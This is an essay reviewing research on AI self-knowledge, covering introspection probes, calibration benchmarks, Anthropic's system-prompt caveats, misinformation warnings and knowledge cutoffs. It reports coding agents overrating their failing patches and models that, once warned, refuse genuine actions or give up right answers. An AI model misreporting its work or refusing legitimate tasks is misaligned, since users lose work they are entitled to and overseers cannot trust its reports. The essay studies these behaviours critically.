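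On factual questions, a probe on the model's own hidden states now did about 5% better than a probe on another model's, but it had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later layers, which fits the idea that the signal reflects whether the model retrieved a fact from memory.

That is real evidence of some private knowledge, though the 5% probably overstates its value. Gemma's signal of its own success usually helps the outside probe predict Llama's success, but it misleads the probe on questions where the models disagree, so the test penalizes the probe. Even if a probe can read the signal, the model may not be able to put it into words.

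Models may also have private knowledge about something other than correctness. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten open models to forecast their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The forecasts were almost unrelated to actual accuracy (correlation 0.04). After the researchers trained the models and used a probe to read out the forecasts, the correlation rose to 0.73 on topics not in the training data.

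But on science and medical topics, the trained forecasts tracked how consistently a model chose the same option more closely than they tracked its accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high forecasts for many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. A model can therefore have useful information about how consistent its answers are and still need outside information about its consistent mistakes.

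### Planting a concept in the network

Another line of research tests for privileged access by changing a model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey added a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as bread, while Claude models processed a prompt unrelated to that concept. He told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. Some of the time the models reported the injection and named the concept, though nothing in the text indicated either, and they rarely reported an injection when there was none.

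The follow-up paper *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how open models detect injected concepts. In Gemma3-27B, some features in the layers just after the injection respond to unusual activations and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". The model detected 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time and gave no false alarms.

This ability depends on training. Before its assistant training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, reliable detection first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers also suspected that assistant training teaches models to deny having internal states, and Gemma had been detecting far more injections than it reported.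 When the researchers removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment every injection also made the model's state unusual, so a model could report injections correctly by noticing that something was odd, without detecting that its activations had changed. They added trials in which a line in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X," pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but often reported an injection on these trials too. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, they still couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

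So the reports may come from a general detector of irregularity. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these experiments have not established introspection, not that models lack it. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and thinks this comes from access to their own learned concepts. But he doesn't think it shows that they're aware of how they process information.

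Which side is right may not matter much for whether models know their limits. A general detector of irregularity could still be useful if wrong answers produced irregular internal states. But a consistent mistake may produce a normal state, and none of the injection experiments tested whether the model could detect its own factual errors. They show that a model's self-report can depend on its internal state, which is necessary for knowing its limits but far from sufficient.

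### Benchmarks of self-knowledge

SelfAware (Yin and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, tested whether models admitted that they could not answer a question. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models knew facts about themselves and their situation, including their training data and limitations, and whether they could recognize their own writing. A model can answer many of these questions by repeating what its developers taught it, so a high score doesn't require privileged access to its own internal states.

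*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 15 abilities. For one ability, each model answered hard science or general questions and said after each one whether it knew how to solve it. The score was the share of questions on which this self-assessment matched the result. In a smaller comparison with 36 people in three groups, the best model score beat every group's average on nine of the 13 abilities tested, while the median model did so on only one. Most models were well behind people in judging their own thinking and knowledge.

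The scoring makes it hard to see whether a model can distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. A model that gets 20 of 100 questions right and says "no" every time scores 80%. The benchmark's confidence score is one minus ECE, which can also improve if all of the model's confidence levels shift by the same amount. Either score could therefore rise if a developer told the model that it usually fails such questions, even if the model got no better at identifying which ones it fails.

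*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) corrected for this by subtracting the score a model would get from a fixed guess based on its average behaviour. Across 18 models, some skill remained, but it was limited. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a simple arithmetic problem with 623. Adding a short misleading statement to the prompt changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini. When asked, both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

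Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its solution to a coding problem would use one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did. It had predicted what a typical programmer would write, because the usual solution uses max(), which was on the list.

Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict each other's behaviour and found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports the same result for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers or each other's.

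*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested 15 older models. In one task, each model ranked four exam questions by how difficult it would find them. The larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Models built to reason before answering did no better than others (68.3% against 68.7%). But when a model got both questions in a pair right, the one that took fewer tokens counted as easier. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly, so token count would have decided most of their pairs, which makes the task more a test of predicting effort than errors.

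Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, along with the correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote questions they could answer. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might pick Berlin because of incomplete information or errors in its training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that the everyday meaning of "berry" would mislead it in a botany question, then answered the question correctly.

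The task is a little unfair, since a model that must supply the correct answer will tend to choose something it knows. Ezra and colleagues point out that a model could have avoided this by, for example, multiplying two primes and asking for the factors of the large product, but no model tried anything similar. The models' explanations are the more interesting result. They sound like common descriptions of why language models fail, but they were wrong about these models and these questions.

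### Outdated self-images

Part of the reason may be that the text used in a model's initial training is older than the model, so it describes earlier language models, many of them weaker. The text may include the claim that language models can't do long arithmetic, which may have been true of every model it describes. A model that applies this claim to itself will underestimate what it can do. It may also place the end of its knowledge too early. Assistant training could have a similar effect if it rewards modesty.

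An informal test by an independent researcher suggests how much a model can underestimate itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had to state its confidence on twelve multiplication problems, with numbers of three to fourteen digits, and then solve them without running code. Under a plain prompt, the model gave 92% for the easiest problem and less than 0.5% for those with eight or more digits. It solved four and gave up on the rest. When told to attempt every problem and to use two methods until the results matched, it solved all twelve, though its confidence on the six hardest was still below 1%.

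The sample is very small, with twelve problems and four runs under each prompt, one of which the researcher discarded as an outlier. The experiment also doesn't show whether the low confidence came from old text, assistant training or something else. Under the plain prompt, the low numbers were accurate, because the model did fail the hard problems once it gave up. Its confidence was wrong when it stayed low after the instructions changed what it could do.

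The researcher also encouraged the model, telling it not to doubt itself and that another copy had solved all twelve problems three times in a row. It then solved six or seven. If a model underestimates its abilities, how they are described to it may affect whether it tries at all. A general warning about mistakes could make it even less likely to try.

Accurate information should therefore raise a model's confidence on some tasks and lower it on others. Suppose a model solves ten long multiplications and fails to settle ten open conjectures, but gives 1% confidence on each multiplication and 60% on each conjecture. Those are roughly the ratings Claude gave the hardest multiplications and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave open problems in geometric analysis. Every right answer has lower confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC is 0. A warning that halves all the confidence ratings leaves AUROC at 0.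 If the developer instead tells the model that it can do long multiplication when it works carefully but rarely settles open conjectures, the model might give 95% and 10%, which would raise AUROC to 1. The model needs no privileged access for this, because each question shows which part of the description applies.

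## General warnings that a model can be wrong or overconfident

The simplest thing a developer can tell a model about itself is that it makes mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps, so anyone can see how its wording of this warning changed between 2024 and 2026.

### How Anthropic's warning changed

Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows that in July 2024 the company told Claude Opus 3 to end certain answers with a short reminder that it might "hallucinate", meaning make things up. The reminder was for answers with a lot of precise information about something so obscure that the internet would mention it only once or twice. Claude had to leave it out if the facts were probably on many web pages. The prompt for the smaller Claude Haiku 3, dated the same day, had no such instruction.

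By November 2024, Anthropic had changed the prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 so that Claude had to give the reminder whenever a question was obscure, whether or not the answer went into detail. Anthropic had also removed the sentence about leaving the reminder out, and now required Claude to warn that it might have invented the citation whenever it mentioned a particular article, paper or book. This warning is close to a pure performative disclaimer, since a reader would get it for *On the Origin of Species* as well as for a conference paper that doesn't exist.

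The reminder about obscure topics could do better than that, but only by separating obscure questions from familiar ones. Suppose a model gets 72 of 80 familiar questions and 8 of 20 obscure ones right, and adds the reminder to all 20 obscure answers. If the reminder counts as lower confidence, AUROC is 0.75 over all 100 answers but 0.5 among the obscure ones, because they all carry the same reminder. Someone who asks only about obscure topics learns that the model is unreliable there, but not which eight answers are right.

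Two other self-descriptions in the Sonnet 3.5 prompt look more useful. One told Claude that it could count words or letters accurately only if it wrote a number next to each one. The other told it that it sometimes overlooked small changes to well-known puzzles, and that it should write out the constraints in the user's message before answering. Both named a task and gave a way to do it better, so they could improve the answer itself.

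Caveats also take up space, and Anthropic soon began to limit them. It told Claude Haiku 3.5 to keep caveats to one sentence per response, and not to mention both its cutoff date and its possible mistakes in the same response. A later prompt for that model replaced the warning about citations on niche topics with an instruction to avoid naming particular works.

The prompts that Anthropic published for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in autumn 2025 no longer include the reminder about hallucination. Anthropic may have replaced it with training, but this is a guess. *comparing system prompts across claude versions (2025)* makes this argument about other instructions that Anthropic dropped when it released Claude 4. The new model could count the letters in "strawberry" without the old instruction, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it to do so.

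Meanwhile, the paragraph on the knowledge cutoff grew. In 2024 it told Claude to answer as a well-informed person from a given month would, and not to dismiss later events as rumours. The autumn 2025 prompts also stated the result of the 2024 US presidential election. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean documentation page, gives the English prompt of 1 September, in which the paragraph also covers doubts unrelated to dates. If Claude cannot verify a web address, figure, name or other fact, it has to say so when it states the fact. If it has no real basis for the fact, it has to say that it doesn't know.

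This wording attaches doubt to individual claims instead of a whole topic. In an answer with twenty details about a minor composer, the 2024 reminder would have covered all twenty, while the 2026 instruction lets Claude mark only the two dates it is unsure of. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the introduction to these pages, explains that for current models the pages give one version of the prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Claude can't look anything up in those chats, so the instruction, taken literally, would apply to nearly every fact it states. Claude has to read "cannot verify" as something like "am not sure of", so how selectively it can apply the instruction depends on how well it can tell which facts it might have wrong.

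The same prompt asks for brief disclaimers and caveats. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, lists this among the changes from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 already had a very similar sentence. The Opus 4.7 prompt also tried to keep Claude from overstating its limits, by telling it to search for a suitable tool before saying that it lacked access to something, such as the user's calendar.

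Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with English prompts, has a version dated 9 November 2026 that lacks the sentence about unverifiable figures and names. It keeps a more general instruction for Claude to say when it isn't certain that something it recalls is true, so Anthropic's wording hasn't become steadily more specific. The same version includes an instruction to avoid stock phrases such as "honest caveat", which suggests that caveats had become a verbal habit.

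Anthropic publishes these changes without measuring their effect, and the published text is only part of the models' instructions. Willison found signs of others, including some on web search and citations. The published prompts also don't apply when developers use Claude through its API. The history therefore shows what Anthropic wanted its models to do, but experiments are needed to test whether a general warning makes models more selective about what they doubt.

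### Doubt in coding agents

Coding agents seem to badly need a warning about overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues tested them on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across four files. When asked to review finished patches, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the patches worked. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when 27% worked, and Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when 22% worked. Before starting work, Gemini's average estimate was 99%, so its estimates could barely distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

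A warning that these agents overrate their work would be true. The bug-hunting prompt that Kaddour and colleagues tried lowered all three agents' confidence, but GPT's fell equally on good and bad patches, and for Gemini and Claude the difference between good and bad patches was too small to be sure of with 100 tasks. The drop in confidence was useful on one failing patch, which was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer found the one-line change sensible and gave it 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. On another failing patch, the bug-hunting reviewer mentioned some minor concerns and still gave 85%.

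In the first case, the lower number came from a defect the reviewer found by reading more code. In the second, the instruction produced something like a caveat. A plain warning that the agent can be wrong would probably produce more responses like the second, since it doesn't tell the agent to look for anything.

Some results that look like better judgement could also come from a uniform drop in ratings. Under the ordinary review prompt, 72% of the ratings on failing patches were 70% or higher. The bug-hunting prompt cut this share to 45%, but lowering every rating would have cut it too. Before work began, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Kaddour and colleagues take this as a sign of productive disagreement, but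 most of the patches failed, so anything that pushes a rating below 50% tends to turn a wrong prediction of success into a right prediction of failure.

Agents can also become less confident without being warned that they may be wrong. The researchers stopped the agents at several points in their work and asked the same model to estimate the probability that the work would succeed.

| Agent | Confidence a quarter of the way through | Confidence three quarters through | Actual success | ECE | AUROC |
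|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 47% | 35% | 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 22% | 0.65 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 27% | 0.31 → 0.21 | 0.62 → 0.52 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but the gap in average confidence between attempts that would succeed and those that would fail stayed within five points. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on eventual successes and 38 points on eventual failures, so its growing doubt was, if anything, slightly misplaced. Gemini may have become better at distinguishing successes from failures, since its AUROC rose, but the link between its loss of confidence and the outcome was not statistically significant.

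The agents had seen more of their own work, which should have helped them much more than a sentence about fallibility would, but they mostly became more pessimistic across the board. A general warning risks producing the same result.

The timing of the question may matter as much as its wording. All three models were slightly better at separating successes from failures before they started than when they reviewed the finished patch (AUROC 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini), though none of these differences is significant on its own. The researchers suspect that seeing a plausible patch raises a model's confidence. Before starting one task, which involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser, an agent put its chance of success at 45% because it might not know the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine. A reviewer from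 the same model then saw a tidy patch and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Without being warned, the first agent had named a specific thing it might not know, which is the kind of response developers hope a warning will produce.

### Warnings about misleading messages

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed measurements for a different kind of warning. The researchers warned models that incoming text might contain misinformation, not that the models themselves might make mistakes. They measured both whether a warning made a model more sceptical and whether it made the model better at telling what to be sceptical of.

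They used signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing judgements under uncertainty. Suppose a model accepts a share $H$ of genuine messages and a share $F$ of false ones. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Two numbers then describe the model's behaviour:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr]$$

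The first, $d'$, measures how well the model separates the two kinds of message. The second, the response criterion $c$, measures how much evidence the model needs before it labels a message as one kind rather than the other.

If a model accepts 84% of genuine messages and 50% of false ones, $d'$ is 1 and $c$ is −0.5. Suppose that after a warning it accepts 50% of the genuine messages and 16% of the false ones. The criterion $c$ has moved from −0.5 to 0.5, but $d'$ is still 1, so the model accepts far fewer false messages without being any better at telling them from genuine ones. This corresponds to a uniform shift in confidence.

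In the first experiment, three models rated the credibility of 250 machine-written stories and 250 pieces of genuine public information. Most of the added messages moved the criterion more than they improved discrimination. With GPT-OSS-20B, warnings and examples moved the criterion by 0.34 to 0.38 and raised AUROC by less than 0.035. With Llama-3.1-8B, even an unrelated message moved the criterion by about 0.3 but barely changed AUROC. Studies of self-descriptions therefore need a control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length. Without one, researchers may attribute to the warning an effect that any extra paragraph would have had.

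There were exceptions. A bare warning raised AUROC by 0.061 for Gemma-2-27B, and a general instruction to be sceptical raised it by 0.094 for GPT-OSS-20B. Both gains are hard to interpret because the machine-written stories were mostly not false. Two people checked 150 of them and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. A higher AUROC here means the model got better at identifying where a text came from, which may have little to do with whether the text is true.

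The second experiment is better evidence. Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 deliberately false notices, such as bogus requests for payment or wrong information about a venue, and paired each with a genuine one. Five models first rated a notice's credibility, then received a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools for doing so. The warning did improve the ratings of these notices, with AUROC rising for every model. The improvement in the models' actions was less impressive.

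| Model | Acted on false notices, no warning → warning | Acted on genuine notices, no warning → warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |

Gemini almost stopped acting on false notices, but it also stopped acting on nearly half of the genuine ones it had handled before. By the formulas above, its $d'$ falls from 1.8 without the warning to 1.4 with it, while $c$ rises from −0.3 to 0.8. For Llama and the two Gemma models, $d'$ falls by a similar amount. These estimates are rough, particularly where a rate is close to 100%, and each fall could be due to chance. Still, there is no evidence here that the warning made the models' actions more selective, even though it had made their ratings more selective.

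The models' ratings were only loosely linked to their actions. Without a warning, the models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. When the researchers rewrote notices to look more like scams, the average credibility rating fell by almost one point on the seven-point scale, but harmful actions fell by only about five percentage points. Qwen's ratings improved after the warning, but its behaviour barely changed.

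Asking for the rating also acted as a warning. When the researchers didn't ask for it, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and from 29% to 48% for Gemini. The same could easily happen in studies of self-descriptions, where researchers usually ask for a confidence score in both the warned and unwarned conditions. If the question alone makes a model more careful, the model will look more careful in the unwarned condition than it is in ordinary use.

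The researchers also tried an intervention closer to a self-description, reminding each model of the rating it had just given. On average this worked about as well as the warning, but with Gemma-2-9B it cut harmful actions to 56%, compared with 79% for the warning. The reminder differed from notice to notice, so it could steer the model away from particular actions.

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to warnings about a model's own errors. A false notice has visible features that a warned model can check, such as an odd request for a password, but a wrong answer from the model's own memory may look exactly like a right one. A warning about the model itself is therefore likely to be less selective than these warnings were. Models may be able to make up for this with internal signals about their own answers, but the signals that researchers have found are only loosely tied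 to correctness. The same method still applies in full, because a study that reports only fewer mistakes doesn't show whether the model's judgement improved or its criterion became stricter.

### Roles, reflection and false warnings

If a warning works because of what it says, a true warning should work better than a false one. Experiments with personas come close to testing this, because they give a model contradictory descriptions of itself. In their 2025 paper *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer questions as an expert, as a layman and as people of various backgrounds. The models' stated confidence changed to match stereotypes of the personas, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

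The role description changed how confident the model sounded but not how accurate it was, so its confidence couldn't have been right under both the expert and layman roles. The layman prompt could still look like an improvement, because any modest description will tend to lower an overconfident model's ECE, whether or not the description is true.

A better test would give models the same warning where it is true and where it is false. The life-expectancy questions that Michael and colleagues used would suit this well, since the models' average confidence was about 24 points too high on the hard version and 11 points too low on the easy one. If a warning about overconfidence lowered confidence by ten points on both versions, the gap would shrink to 14 points on the hard questions and grow to 21 on the easy ones, leaving the average gap unchanged. A model that used both the warning and the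 difficulty of the question would lower its confidence only on the hard version.

Prompts can also tell a model to reflect on its certainty without calling it unreliable. *MetaFaith*, the 2025 paper that scores hedges claim by claim, tested prompts based on metacognition, people's ability to judge their own thinking. The prompts told the model to reflect on how certain it was, or to act as if it were good at sensing its own uncertainty, and to word its claims accordingly. Ordinary requests to express uncertainty had helped only slightly. The metacognitive prompts improved the match between wording and internal confidence by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new answers to the originals 83% of the time.

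These are among the more encouraging results for prompting, partly because the measure assesses each claim, so a blanket caveat scores poorly. But it compares a model's words with its internal confidence, so it doesn't detect mistakes that the model makes consistently. The most successful prompts also weren't warnings. A prompt that describes a model as good at sensing its own uncertainty overstates most models' ability, and it may have helped by directing the model's attention to that uncertainty.

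### Telling a model to decline when unsure

Some warnings come with an instruction to say "I don't know". This prevents errors at the cost of some right answers, and whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how selective the model is and how often it was wrong to begin with. If a wrong answer again costs $\lambda$ points for every point that a right one earns, an instruction that avoids $E$ errors and loses $L$ right answers is worth having when

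$$\lambda E > L$$

If an instruction makes a model decline questions at random, the model loses right and wrong answers in proportion to how many of each it gives. When the model is right 60% of the time, the instruction helps only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That threshold rises to 19 times for a model that is right 95% of the time. Such an instruction therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, and a developer who copies it from an old prompt into a new one may make the product worse.

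*Beyond Belief* tested a similar choice, in which models decided whether to act on a notice rather than whether to answer. For every 100 false and 100 genuine notices, the warning stopped Gemini from acting on 22 of the false ones and 41 of the genuine ones. With equal numbers of each, the warning is worth using if a harmful action is at least twice as bad as a missed legitimate one. If only one notice in a hundred is false, the harmful action has to be about 185 times as bad. For Gemma-2-27B, which lost only 7 legitimate actions for every 20 harmful ones it avoided, the figure is about 35. Either ratio could be reasonable for a fraudulent bank transfer, but not for a calendar entry.

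A model can also give up right answers that it knows well, as Wu and colleagues found when they led models to believe they were incapable. An instruction to decline when unsure is milder, but it still depends on what the model counts as "unsure", and a general warning may broaden that. Since models make little use of their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, a warning that makes this confidence more accurate won't necessarily improve the decision.

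Developers can avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance which questions a model shouldn't answer from memory. Anthropic's November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 does this for doses of over-the-counter medicine for children. If Claude can't find the product's label, it must not give a number from memory and has to send the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The rule applies however sure Claude is, so it doesn't require Claude to know when it is wrong. Claude will withhold some correct answers, but the rule covers a narrow set of questions where a small error can seriously hurt someone.

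## Telling a model its knowledge cutoff and today's date

A cutoff date helps a model identify which of its answers to doubt, which a general warning does not. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a study of models' knowledge across languages, lists December 2025 as the cutoff for GPT-5.5. A model with that cutoff can trust its memory of a 2023 election but should doubt any result it gives for one held in late 2026. Developers often add today's date as well, because many questions contain no date. Someone who asks who runs a company wants the current answer, and the model can judge how outdated its answer may be only if it knows how long ago its cutoff was.

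A model has to infer its own cutoff from what it learned in training, because it can't look the date up. It learns little about the last months before the cutoff because people go on writing about events for years. When a developer collects the training text, an event from three years ago may have thousands of articles about it, while one from last month has a few news reports. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) suggests that this imbalance is one reason models that have learned both an old and a new answer to a question sometimes give the old one, though it tests this explanation only indirectly. A model may also give, as its own, the cutoff of an earlier model described in its training text.

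### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared the cutoff a developer states, the cutoff the model gives when asked, and the date when the model's answers get worse. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers would have been hard to predict. The same language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used an algorithm to look for dates when the average grade dropped suddenly.

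| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

All three models gave a cutoff date well before their knowledge ran out. For Grok-4, the developer's date was about right, so putting it in the prompt would correct the model's error. For gpt-oss-120b, the developer's date was ten months later than the measured drop, and the model's own date was two years earlier.

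No single cutoff date describes Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge well. Its average grade was 1.25 for events up to early 2023, 0.93 for the next 22 months and 0.05 after that. It declined 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions in these periods. Telling it that its knowledge ended in January 2025 would be accurate about its training data, but could make it more confident about 2023 and 2024, where its knowledge was patchy. Some of the lower grades may also reflect reluctance to answer, since a model trained to decline questions about recent events gets the same grade as one that knows nothing about them.

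The measured drop also depends on how the questions are worded. In *Test of Time* (2025), researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's daily list of events, then had a model reword them without changing the options. GPT-4's accuracy was 1.0 point lower on events after its cutoff than on earlier events with the original wording, but 2.8 points higher with the new wording.

Even a correct cutoff date in a prompt can become wrong if the company changes the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, asked every day for its cutoff, usually answered January 2026 but answered August 2026 on six days. Its comments were longer and its ratings differed on those days, so Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under the same name. A developer who had written "January 2026"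 into a prompt would probably not have noticed the change.

### What models claim to know about dated facts

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models' claims fact by fact to find out whether financial researchers can trust a model that "predicts" past events. If a model already remembers the inflation rate for June 2023, its prediction of that rate doesn't measure its forecasting skill.

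Their benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and decisions by the Federal Reserve to raise, lower or keep its interest rate. The researchers asked about each fact in four ways:

- The value question offers four possible values, or three outcomes for a Federal Reserve decision.
- The recall question offers every value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess by a model that doesn't know.
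- The prediction question asks the model to predict the value, again with each option marked as known or unknown.
- The dated prediction question adds an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the previous month, and to answer as the model would on that date.

Some of these facts are easy to guess. For 47% of the numerical ones, repeating last month's value gives the right option, and the Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months. When measuring knowledge, the researchers therefore dropped the easy numerical facts and gave the three Federal Reserve outcomes equal weight. This left 1,340 controlled facts, of which guessing would get about 27% right.

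| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

GPT-5 knew far more than it claimed. Comparing 76% with 38% slightly overstates the gap, because the 38% covers all 2,226 facts rather than only the controlled ones. Based on Qian and colleagues' other results, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, still far below 76%.

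GPT-5's claims about what it knew were still informative. If "I know" counts as high confidence and "I don't know" as low confidence, these figures give an AUROC of roughly 0.73. Much of this came from the dates of the facts. GPT-5's measured knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024, and it said it didn't know any of the 231 controlled facts from after that. Overall, GPT-5 was 34 points more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on facts it said it didn't, but the difference was 18 points among facts from the same period. GPT-5 therefore already used its cutoff quite well, so stating the date would probably add little.

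It was worse at recognizing what it knew from before the cutoff. It said it didn't know 46% of those facts, but got 75% of them right. Share prices were the extreme case, where it got 59% right but claimed to know only 5%.

Calling all these disclaimers false would be too harsh. A model that is 75% sure of a share price has to choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value", and neither is accurate. Picking the right price from a list is also easier than recalling it. Still, a forecasting test built only from facts that GPT-5 said it didn't know would include many answers it remembered.

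Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite problem. Its accuracy on these facts fell towards the guessing level after mid-2021, but its answers still claimed knowledge of facts from as late as early 2023. Its developer, Meta, gives the cutoff as December 2023, as do the model's own answers. On the news questions in LLMLagBench, its accuracy dropped in February and September 2023. The model's knowledge of major news seems to extend much later than its knowledge of monthly statistics, so one cutoff date can't be right for both.

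### Pretending that it is an earlier date

The dated prediction question shows how easily models' claims to know something can change without any change in their knowledge. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume an earlier date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Claims of knowledge also fell from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o and from 63% to zero for Llama-3.3-70B, and accuracy barely changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead claimed to know more often, rising from 37% to 46%, and its accuracy didn't change either.

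The instruction removed nearly all the information in GPT-5's claims about whether it knew an answer. A model that says "I don't know" 99 times out of 100 has an AUROC close to 0.5, regardless of which answer it claims to know. GPT-5 gave a disclaimer with almost every answer and still got three quarters of them right, so the disclaimers had become performative.

The instruction clearly changed what GPT-5 said without changing what it knew, but it also asked GPT-5 to pretend that the date was, say, 31 May 2023. Nobody knew June's inflation rate on that day, so the role required GPT-5 to say "I don't know", and its only mistake was to give the right number anyway. A true self-description would give the real date and the model's real cutoff, which FinDendro doesn't test.

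*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B could avoid using their knowledge of later events when told to act as if they had an earlier cutoff. The test included only questions that the models could answer correctly without this instruction, so that a failure to answer wouldn't simply reflect missing knowledge. On direct questions about later events, the models respected the pretended cutoff in 65% to 81% of cases. This fell to between 39% and 62% when a later event affected the answer but the question didn't mention it.

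Asking the models to restate their cutoff in one short sentence before answering raised the second range to between 53% and 68%. But asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success on the indirect questions from 51% to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff, which the model then used.

They also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events had ever happened, with a pretend cutoff set zero to nine years before each event. Having the model restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates raised its success rate from 72% to 90%. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%. Because the test had no questions about events before the cutoff, it can't show whether the model respected the date or just became more likely to say "no".

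A stated cutoff can also make a model claim more. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose cutoff OpenAI gives as October 2023, replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on 15 November. The model may have already known this, or it may have guessed, since newspapers were discussing a November visit in October. If it guessed, the later cutoff only made it more likely to state a guess as fact.

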